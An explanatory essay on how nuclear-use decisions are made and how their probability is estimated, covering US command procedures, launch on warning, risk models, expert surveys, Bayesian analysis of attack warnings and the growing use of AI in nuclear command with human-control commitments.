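# Nuclear decisions as low-probability, high-impact events: how rarity and catastrophe shape reasoning, and what this means for AI in nuclear command

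## What a nuclear decision is and why it counts as rare and catastrophic

A nuclear decision is a national leader's choice whether to use nuclear weapons, either in response to a reported attack or on the leader's own initiative in a war or crisis. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only the United States has used them in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nuclear use is a standard example of a low-probability, high-impact event because it is unlikely in any one year but its consequences would be catastrophic.

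States stay ready to make nuclear decisions at all times, even though such decisions are rare. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is made up of the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Outsiders know most about the American version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

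### How the United States would decide

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service derives this "sole authority" from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. Under either reading, generals can advise, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but the Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

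Satellites would probably give the first sign of an attack, because their infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket launch. Ground radars would then track the missiles in flight. Warning officers look for agreement between the two, a rule the military calls "dual phenomenology." The two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, so a fault in an infrared detector should not also produce a radar echo.

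*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces the US decision process in a hypothetical Russian first strike. Officers first hold a conference to assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Following a script, the participants tell the president what the sensors show and explain the options, most of which planners wrote long before. A military aide carries a book of these plans in a briefcase called the "football". The president can pick one of the plans or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for a different option.

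To give the order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon and STRATCOM then turn the order into short encrypted messages to missile crews, submarines and bombers, where at least two people must confirm and act together. Hays describes this arrangement as an "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. These aims conflict because each additional check against a wrong launch takes time that may not be available for a correct one.

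### The clock, and launch on warning

According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to the coast perhaps half that. To retaliate before the attack damages American weapons or the command system, the president and the military would have to detect and assess the attack, confer, decide, and order and carry out a launch within the flight time. Some analysts unofficially estimate that the president would have less than ten of the 30 minutes, which implies that the other steps take more than twenty. If those steps took as long during a fifteen-minute flight, the president would have no time to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

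Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. The alternatives are to wait for the first explosions before launching, or to absorb the entire attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Hays uses "launch under attack" to mean a launch after the first explosions, while the Research Service uses it to mean launch on warning. The US government does not say which course it would favour, and according to Hays its plans contain elements of all three.

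Critics want to remove the prompt option. They point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one of them within the half hour would have started a global war. Without the option, a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already wait, that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. Both sides accept that a president could wait, since some submarines would probably survive. They disagree about what a frightened person would do with the prompt option and a few minutes to use it, and the public record contains no case of a president making that choice under that time pressure.

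Many nuclear decisions would not have to be made this quickly. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and no law stops a president from using them first when no missile is in the air and there are days to think, for example in a losing conventional war. There are therefore two routes to nuclear use, one through a warning of attack and one through a crisis, and each needs its own probability estimate.

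### Three probabilities that people confuse

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that measures how likely something is. The probability of nuclear war has to be judged from indirect evidence because the event is too rare for its frequency to be counted. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened, such as nuclear use given a crisis. A base rate is the probability of an event before the evidence at hand, such as an alarm, is taken into account.

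Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its loss. If, for illustration, nuclear war had a yearly probability of 0.2% and would kill 100 million people, the expected loss would be 0.002 × 100,000,000 = 200,000 lives a year, the same as for a disease that reliably kills 200,000 people every year. But no single year would match that average. Nearly all years would bring no deaths from nuclear war, which makes the expected loss hard to take seriously.

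Three quantities get mixed up in discussions of nuclear risk: the yearly probability of nuclear war, the probability that a given alarm is real, and the probability that a leader orders nuclear use once in a severe crisis. An invented world with round numbers keeps them apart. Suppose that a severe crisis occurs in 2% of years and fills the year, that all nuclear use grows out of such crises, and that a leader orders it in one crisis out of ten. Then

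P(war in a year) = P(crisis in a year) × P(use given a crisis) = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002.

Over 100,000 years, this world has 2,000 crises and 200 nuclear wars. Suppose also that half of the wars begin with a strike that the target country's sensors detect, and that the same sensors produce one false alarm a year, whether or not there is a crisis. The sensors would then produce 100 real alarms and 100,000 false ones, with 2,000 of the false alarms in crisis years.

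| Quantity | Counted per | Value in the invented world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of nuclear war | year | 0.2% |
| Probability that an alarm is real | alarm | 0.1% overall; about 5% in a crisis year |
| Probability that a leader orders use | severe crisis | 10% |

With the same sensors and the same signal, an alarm is about fifty times more likely to be real in a crisis year, only because the base rate is higher. A leader deep in a crisis faces the 10% risk, whatever the yearly figure is.

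In the real world, only the yearly probability of nuclear use, judged before the year begins, is clearly low. Published estimates of it vary, but 81 years without nuclear use rule out the high end. If the probability were a constant 10% a year, the chance of a run that long would be about one in 5,000.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the circumstances in which it occurs. Every alarm of nuclear attack so far has been false, which is strong evidence about alarms when tensions are low but much weaker evidence about an alarm during a war between nuclear powers.

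There is hardly any record from which to estimate the chance of nuclear use in a severe crisis. Hays notes that American forces have gone to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert, only once, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Even if the world has come through five crises that severe, and the chance of nuclear use in each was 20%, all five would still have ended without it about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The record is consistent with a probability of 20% or one close to zero, so a leader in a severe crisis cannot take reassurance from the yearly risk.

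### What makes it unlike a routine decision

Most of what we know about good judgement comes from decisions people make repeatedly. A loan officer sees within a year or two which borrowers default, and adjusts. Nuclear policymakers get very little feedback of this kind. They learn within the hour that an alarm was false, but they can never cleanly test larger beliefs, such as the belief that a threat deterred an enemy, because either sound policy or luck would produce peace.

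Chatham House, the London think tank, consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries about nuclear decision-making and concluded that the stakes are extremely high but there is little opportunity to learn and practice. Some of the former officials had tried to train senior leaders and encountered the attitude that people of that rank didn't need it. They thought training would be easier to introduce at lower levels. If this is typical, the person whose choice matters most may have practiced the least of anyone in the chain of command. Studying past cases can't make up for much of this lack of practice, because few have open records. Researchers keep returning to the Cuban crisis, but Chatham House warns against treating it as a manual because it reflected two particular leaders and an early stage of the arms race.

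No one can recall or disable an intercontinental ballistic missile once it has left the silo. Bombers, by contrast, can turn back after take-off, and a bank can renegotiate a bad loan or change its rules after a bad year. A president who launches missiles by mistake therefore cannot reverse the decision, which makes this error harder to correct than waiting by mistake. Waiting may mean losing the silo-based missiles and part of the command system, but the president would probably still have submarines.

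The fourth difference is time, but it is the least absolute, because emergency doctors also decide in minutes and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. Doctors, however, have seen hundreds of similar patients, and a president with minutes to respond to a warning would have no comparable experience.

### Artificial intelligence in NC3 by late 2026

Nuclear command has used automation for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the systems now in use as narrow, meaning that each does one specific task, such as monitoring equipment, predicting failures or training operators. Early-warning systems apply fixed rules to identify a missile launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Pathfinder, a tool at the North American air defence command, merges data from more than 300 sensors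 into one picture.

Proposals for newer AI concentrate on three functions:

- **Warning.** Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds two further possibilities: comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and spotting faulty sensors.
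- **Data fusion.** In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss.
- **Planning support.** Mishra and Reiner expect military decision-support systems, meaning software that assesses information or proposes options but does not itself decide, to generate and compare courses of action in seconds.

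Analysts disagree about how quickly the US military is adopting AI for nuclear operations. Mishra and Reiner see momentum, based mostly on a change in official language. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, but by 2025 STRATCOM was planning to use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although efforts such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity continue.

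They are probably right about priorities, but they may understate how much AI reaches nuclear command indirectly. Some missile-warning radars also serve missile defence, so software that the Pentagon buys to track missiles can contribute to a nuclear warning even if no one started a nuclear AI project. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account, based on contracts and commanders' statements, in which AI is entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens. However, contracts are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it already has running.

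In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". Executive policy goes further. Since 2022 the executive branch has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which covers the warning and the briefing as well as the order.

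Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement of this kind. The wording in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no statements from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement |
|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions (2022, reaffirmed May 2026) |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" of its weapons at all times (June 2022) |
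| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (August 2022, with the US and UK) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024, with the US); humans bear "ultimate responsibility" (November 2025) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (2026) |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
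| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over employment decisions (comment on a UN resolution) |

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, so a president could approve a strike after reading an assessment written by software and still comply with it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call the statement an agreement, only evidence that both countries share an intent. In the same conversation, his former colleague Chris McGuire called the popular summary "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he wants AI throughout early warning but not in the choice to launch.

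No one has settled where that line runs. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports continuing academic debate over what "meaningful human control" means, and Russia opposes putting the phrase into international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. As of 19 November 2026, it was unclear whether Washington and Beijing had followed up on their 2024 statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That day, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release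 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

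## Estimating the probability of nuclear war from almost no record

Governments need some idea of the yearly probability of nuclear war to decide how quickly to disarm or how many missiles to keep ready for launch. Counting past nuclear wars helps little. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, warn against relying even on the only nuclear war so far. In 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, so it could use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. Leaving that war out gives a record of 81 years, from 1946 to 2026, with no events.

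### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

Suppose that each year is a separate trial with the same unknown probability p of nuclear use in war. The chance of getting through 81 years without it is then (1 − p)⁸¹. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, devised a rule for estimating p from a record like this. It assumes that, before any evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then weights each value by the chance it gave to what actually happened. The weights are 82(1 − p)⁸¹, where the factor of 82 makes them add up to 1, and the average value of p is

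∫₀¹ p × 82(1 − p)⁸¹ dp = 1/83 ≈ 1.2% a year.

After n years without an event, Laplace's rule puts the probability of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2). This estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. With no years of evidence, the rule gives 1/2, which nobody believes about nuclear war in an ordinary year. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives extra weight to yearly probabilities near 0 and 1, and lowers the estimate from the actual record to about 0.6%.

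A different approach needs no starting assumption. It finds the value of p at which the record would be surprising, usually defined as having only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%, which is the 95% upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound after n trials without a failure at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Here that is 3/81, or about 3.7%.

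The record sets no lower bound on p, because smaller values fit it better. The table shows how well some constant annual probabilities fit the past and what they would imply for the next century. The last column is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 1.2% | 38% | 70% |
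| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

Going without a nuclear war since 1945 is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%. Someone who thought in 1945 that 1% was ten times more plausible than 0.1% should therefore still favour 1% today, by about five to one. The difference matters because the chance of a nuclear war within a century is about 63% at an annual risk of 1%, but about 10% at 0.1%.

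Compounding a single best guess can also mislead. An annual probability p of 1.2% compounds to 70% over a century, but averaging the century's risk over all values of p, with Laplace's weights, gives 1 − 82/182, or 55%. The average is lower because p may well be small, in which case another century would probably pass without a war.

The formula also assumes that the risk never falls. In *Reflections*, a chapter reviewing several ways to assess nuclear risk, Scouras considers this assumption improbable and distrusts projections of a decade or more. He has a point, but even a falling yearly risk can add up to a large total. If the yearly probability started at 1% and fell by 3% of its value each year, the chance of ever having a nuclear war would be about 28%.

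### What near misses add

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman, a Stanford engineer and cryptographer, compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A long run of tails is weak evidence about the probability of heads, and it is less reassuring if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling. Hellman wants analysts to study these near misses with probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for nuclear power plants. The method breaks a disaster into a chain of steps and estimates the probability of each, using partial failures as part of the evidence.

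Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal accidents before July 2000, so by simple counting it was the safest plane in the air. However, its tires failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures pierced a fuel tank. That July, a tire burst and ruptured a tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concordes had burst tires and leaked fuel before, and analysts could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the rough odds of a fire and a crash. Hellman thinks such an analysis might have led to the fleet being grounded in time.

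Hellman applies the same reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer persuaded him not to fire. Hellman suggests that 25% would not be an unreasonable estimate of the chance that this incident led to nuclear use, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. To estimate the later steps, from first use to full war, he would look at war games that ended badly and earlier failures of deterrence, such as the start of the First World War.

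He estimates the yearly risk more simply, by ruling out values that are clearly too high or too low and taking what lies between. Ten percent a year is too high because the world got through 66 years of nuclear deterrence, counting from 1955, without a nuclear war. He considers 0.1% too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before the risk became serious. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and he thinks that at least one of fifteen crises like the Cuban one would probably end in nuclear war. His estimate is 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, that range gives a 25% to 92% chance of nuclear war.

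The upper limit is sound, and Laplace's assumptions would allow an even tighter one. The lower limit depends almost entirely on how dangerous crises like the Cuban missile crisis are. If one happens every 66 years, each must carry at least a 6.6% chance of nuclear war for the yearly risk from these crises to reach 0.1%. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange in the Cuban crisis at one in 100, or about 0.015% a year. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, which would give 0.5% to 0.8% a year if he meant nuclear war, but he may have meant any war with the Soviet Union.

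Hellman argues that estimates from the time need revising, because American leaders did not know about the torpedoes or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. That is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it does not show by how much.

In an earlier model, from 2008, Hellman multiplied four quantities to estimate the yearly rate of full-scale war from a crisis of the Cuban type:

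rate of war = rate of initiating events × P(crisis given an event) × P(nuclear use given a crisis) × P(full-scale war given use).

Hellman took the first two values from history, at 0.06 a year and 0.33. The other two had no historical record, so he used a range, which Baum and colleagues report as 0.1 to 0.5 for both. This gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman later recalled using a range of 0.01 to 0.5 for nuclear use in a crisis, which would lower the bottom figure to 0.002%. The model covers only one route to war, and he has since said that he chose cautious numbers in 2008 to avoid appearing alarmist.

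Even the numbers from history are shaky. They came from just three initiating events, one of which was the Cuban crisis itself, and Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there could have been one such event or five. Their own model tries to cover every route. It adds up two products:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats that could provoke a first strike × P(strike given a threat)) + (rate of false beliefs of being under nuclear attack × P(launch given a false belief)).

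These are the crisis and warning routes from the previous section, which the model divides into 14 scenarios. Six belong to the crisis route, which can begin with a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and can escalate on purpose or by accident. The authors also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, but declined to calculate a probability because it would have required "considerable guesswork."

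They were stopped by disagreement about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. They cite one group of historians and analysts who think that many came very close, and another author who thinks that none since 1945 has. Accounts of the submarine incident alone differ widely. In some, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov prevented the launch of the torpedo, while in others he helped calm the captain but the submarine was never close to firing. An analyst who accepts Hellman's 25% and one who accepts the milder account would enter very different numbers in the same model.

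### What experts and forecasters expect

Another option is to ask experts. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ran the largest survey of this kind for the Forecasting Research Institute. Between March and May 2024 they asked nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. They also asked members of the American public. The last column of the table converts each median to a yearly probability by spreading the risk evenly over 21 years.

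| Group | Respondents | Median by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | about 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | about 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | about 0.5% |

The spread of the experts' estimates is more informative than their median. A quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 18.5% or more, so choosing a different expert can change the answer more than switching from experts to superforecasters. Those with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates pointed to the long record of deterrence and noted that killing 10 million people would probably take an extensive attack on cities.

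The superforecasters have the better track record, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved in one to six months. Nobody has shown that this skill extends to forecasting an event that has never happened over a 21-year period. The experts may not be typical of their field. The researchers emailed 514 specialists, and 110 experts completed the first survey, 40% of them aged between 20 and 34. Very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The researchers discarded at least one answer from 50 of the 151 experts and superforecasters because it contradicted their other numbers or written reasoning.

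Earlier surveys gave a wide range of results, partly because they asked about different events. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. In 2005, 79 security experts put the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or 2.2% a year. No attack occurred in that decade, but there was an 80% chance of that outcome even if their estimate was right. In 2022, 12 experts put the probability of nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 3.4%, or about 0.12% a year. A group that expects some nuclear use but little escalation could give a high answer to the 2005 question and a low one to the 2022 question without contradiction.

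Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a newer pilot study that separates these issues by asking forecasters and experts about both nuclear use and what would follow it. The study's designers use the amount of disagreement to measure how uncertain the forecasts are. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar announcement, gives medians of 5% and 1%, but these appear to come from the 2024 survey, so they don't independently support it.

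### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates vary partly because near misses are disputed and questions are worded differently. The rest of the variation comes from deeper problems with predicting the future from this particular past.

The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. He uses a constant risk anyway because nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come. That is reasonable for estimating the risk over a child's lifetime, but much less so for estimating the risk over the next year, because a forecaster can already see whether nuclear powers are fighting.

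Neighbouring years also share leaders, weapons and alliances, so they are not independent trials, and a quiet year that follows another adds less evidence than the calculation with 81 trials assumes. If nearly all the danger lies in severe crises, the trials to count are crises rather than years. The previous section's illustration of five crises without nuclear use would give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the probability of nuclear use per crisis, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The rule of three would give 60%, which is too high because the shortcut works only when the number of trials is large.

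The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because people must be alive to count the years without nuclear war. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, every observer in 2026 would look back on 81 years without one, whether the yearly probability had been 0.01% or 10%. Baum and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably higher than an estimate based on the historical frequency.

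How much higher depends on a philosophical choice about how to reason from one's own existence. If 1,000 worlds had a risk of 1% a year and another 1,000 had a risk of 0.1%, about 443 of the riskier worlds and 922 of the safer ones would still be without a war after 81 years. Someone who reasons as if they could be in any surviving world should still favour the lower risk by about two to one, while someone who thinks they were bound to see a clean record, whatever the risk, should learn nothing from it. The problem is much smaller for limited wars. A nuclear war that killed 10 million people would leave billions to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is ordinary evidence.

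Finally, the model behind an estimate may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that this matters most when the estimated probability is very small. The full probability of war has two parts:

P(war) = P(model sound) × P(war if sound) + P(model flawed) × P(war if flawed).

Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the model contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the model's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If another model gives 1%, and the risk would be 0.1% if that model were flawed, the same 10% chance of a mistake only lowers the overall risk to 0.91%. A very low estimate of nuclear risk therefore needs much stronger support than a moderate one, and no model of nuclear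 war has been tested in a way that could provide it.

### Whether a single number is worth having

Hellman wants to estimate the risk of nuclear war to help settle whether the US can keep relying on deterrence. James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, said that the country would have to rely on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, another former defense secretary, said that doing so would "destroy nations". An estimate within a factor of ten or even a hundred could help decide between these views. Hellman would accept a risk of one in 100 million a year, about the same as the risk of an asteroid impact that causes extinction. At 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience nuclear war.

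Hellman is almost certainly right that the risk is far above the asteroid level. Even Bundy's estimate of one in 100, with one such crisis every 66 years, gives a yearly risk about 15,000 times higher. But it would also give a child born today only about a 1.3% chance of seeing a nuclear war from this cause. Hellman's conclusion that McNamara was right requires a risk nearer 1% a year, and the evidence for that is his judgement about how crises would go.

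In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett thinks that case studies are unlikely to yield clear point estimates but can reveal which paths to nuclear use deserve more attention. He identifies twelve episodes in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised use. Some of the most serious deliberations came when a nuclear power faced a costly conventional war, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam. This pattern gives governments a specific danger to watch for, which an annual probability such as 1% does not. States have strong reasons to hide close calls, so Bennett expects the true number to be higher.

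Scouras also argues that listing the possible outcomes and the steps that lead to them is useful, even if nobody can put a probability on every step. He criticises surveys that ask one expert to judge the whole risk instead of dividing the problem among people who know its parts. He would still report experts' honest probability ranges if they turned out to be enormous, because ranges that wide would undermine the comfortable belief that the risk of global nuclear war is low. Hellman considers reducing the risk at least as important as estimating it. The two differ mainly over whether today's methods can support a figure of 1%, or only a wide range that includes it.

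The most official judgement, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), is closer to Scouras and Bennett's view. Congress mandated the study, and its committee reviewed the available methods without performing a risk analysis of its own. The committee found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war and many possible, interdependent routes to it. It called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear" because the uncertainties are so large and decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept. It listed order-of-magnitude estimates like Hellman's among the methods but cautioned that analysts had not yet tested the approach widely.

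The National Academies committee was more positive about narrower questions, such as whether the communications in a nuclear command system work as intended. It also concluded that relative risks, meaning how much one option raises or lowers the danger compared with another, may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones. In the second phase of the study, it found that US agencies already analyse many specific nuclear risks, but that few of their analyses address the overall risk of nuclear war. The committee wanted the government to prioritise specific assessments of the risk of nuclear use.

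In the 2024 survey, experts estimated how much particular events and policies would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple it, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would slightly more than double it. Williams and colleagues also asked about six policies, including a moratorium on high-risk AI models in NC3. The median expert expected a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to cut the risk by 25%, and all six policies together to halve it. Two experts who put the risk at 1% and 18% can agree on such a ranking and support the same network. However, these figures rest on the same untested judgement as the yearly estimates.

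## Deciding whether an attack warning is real

An officer whose screen has just shown incoming missiles needs to know how likely it is that the alarm is real. Bayes' rule gives that probability from three numbers: the base rate of attacks, the share of attacks that the sensors detect, and how often the sensors raise an alarm when there is no attack.

### Bayes' rule applied to an alarm

With the vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is

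P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)].

The part before the division sign covers real alarms, and the part in square brackets covers all alarms, real and false.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a serious false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the sensors detect 99% of attacks. Over ten million days, there would be about 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real about 1% of the time (99 out of 10,099). False alarms outnumber real ones by about a hundred to one, even though the sensors detect nearly every attack, because attacks are so rare.

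If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 a day and the sensors stayed the same, ten million days would produce 99,000 real alarms and 9,900 false ones. An alarm would then be real about 91% of the time.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990, whatever they were before. It raises them from 1:99,999 to about 1:101 in peacetime, and from 1:99 to 10:1 in the crisis.

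| Chance of an attack that day | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Nobody in a crisis could tell whether the daily chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, yet going from the lower figure to the higher one turns an alarm with an even chance of being real into one that looks nearly certain. A daily chance of 1 in 100 is also very high. Over 30 days, it would mean a 26% chance of at least one attack.

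The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, and the example assumes a lower one than the American record shows. Two US senators investigated after a run of alarms in 1979 and 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 147 conferences in 18 months at which officers assessed a possible threat to North America, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms, or about one every 137 days, went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. At that rate, the crisis alarm in the example would have about a 58% chance of being real, instead of 91%. The false-alarm rate might also rise in a crisis, when both sides move forces and test missiles and operators are more inclined to see an attack.

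A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, which it is not if both signals pass through the same faulty computer. Suppose that an independent radar would detect 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 1% of the satellites' false alarms. If the radar confirms the alarm, the odds that the attack is real rise by another factor of 99, which brings even the peacetime alarm to a probability of about 50%. If the radar shows nothing by the time missiles should be in view, the odds fall by the same factor, and the probability that the crisis alarm is real drops from 91% to about 9%. Waiting a few minutes for the radar can therefore help more than any improvement to the satellites.

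### How sure a president would have to be

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, after all the evidence so far. Let F be the extra loss from launching when there is no attack, compared with waiting. Let M be the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real, compared with launching. The expected cost of launching is then (1 − p) × F, the expected cost of waiting is p × M, and launching is better only if

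p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F/(F + M).

If F is nine times M, the threshold is 90%. The crisis alarm, at 91%, is just above it, but would fall below it if the daily chance of an attack were 1 in 200. If F is 99 times M, the threshold is 99%, and both alarms fall well below it.

Both losses are open to dispute. Launching in error would start a nuclear war, and the deaths would depend on the targets and the other side's response. A leader who believed that war was about to break out anyway would put F much lower, because the mistake would only bring the war forward. This belief is most likely in a crisis, which is also when an alarm looks most credible.

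M is harder to estimate. Launching does not stop the warheads already on their way, so the loss from waiting is whatever the missiles they destroy would have achieved. William Odom, an army officer on the White House national security staff, thought this would be little. In a declassified 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that prompt launches would strike "empty Soviet silos". He also thought warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack.

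Someone who feared that the first warheads would kill the president and cut off the surviving forces would put M far higher, since there might be no retaliation at all. M is also higher for a country with few missile submarines at sea. The value of retaliation once deterrence has failed is a moral question that no estimate of damage can settle. If having the option to launch promptly strengthens deterrence, it lowers the base rate of attacks but does not raise M once missiles seem to be in the air.

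The same formula gives a much lower threshold for steps that commanders can reverse. Starting bombers' engines does little harm if the alarm is false and may save the bombers if it is real. If M is a thousand times F for that step, the threshold is about 0.1%, so even a peacetime alarm with a 1% chance of being real justifies starting the engines. But the formula leaves out how the other side might react to seeing the bombers get ready.

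### False alarms in the American system

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack, with a certainty of 99.9% according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had detected the moon, which had risen directly in line with one of its beams, according to *BMEWS*, a history of the radar system. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and a radar that looks for missiles a few thousand kilometres away can mistake it for the quick echo of a later pulse.

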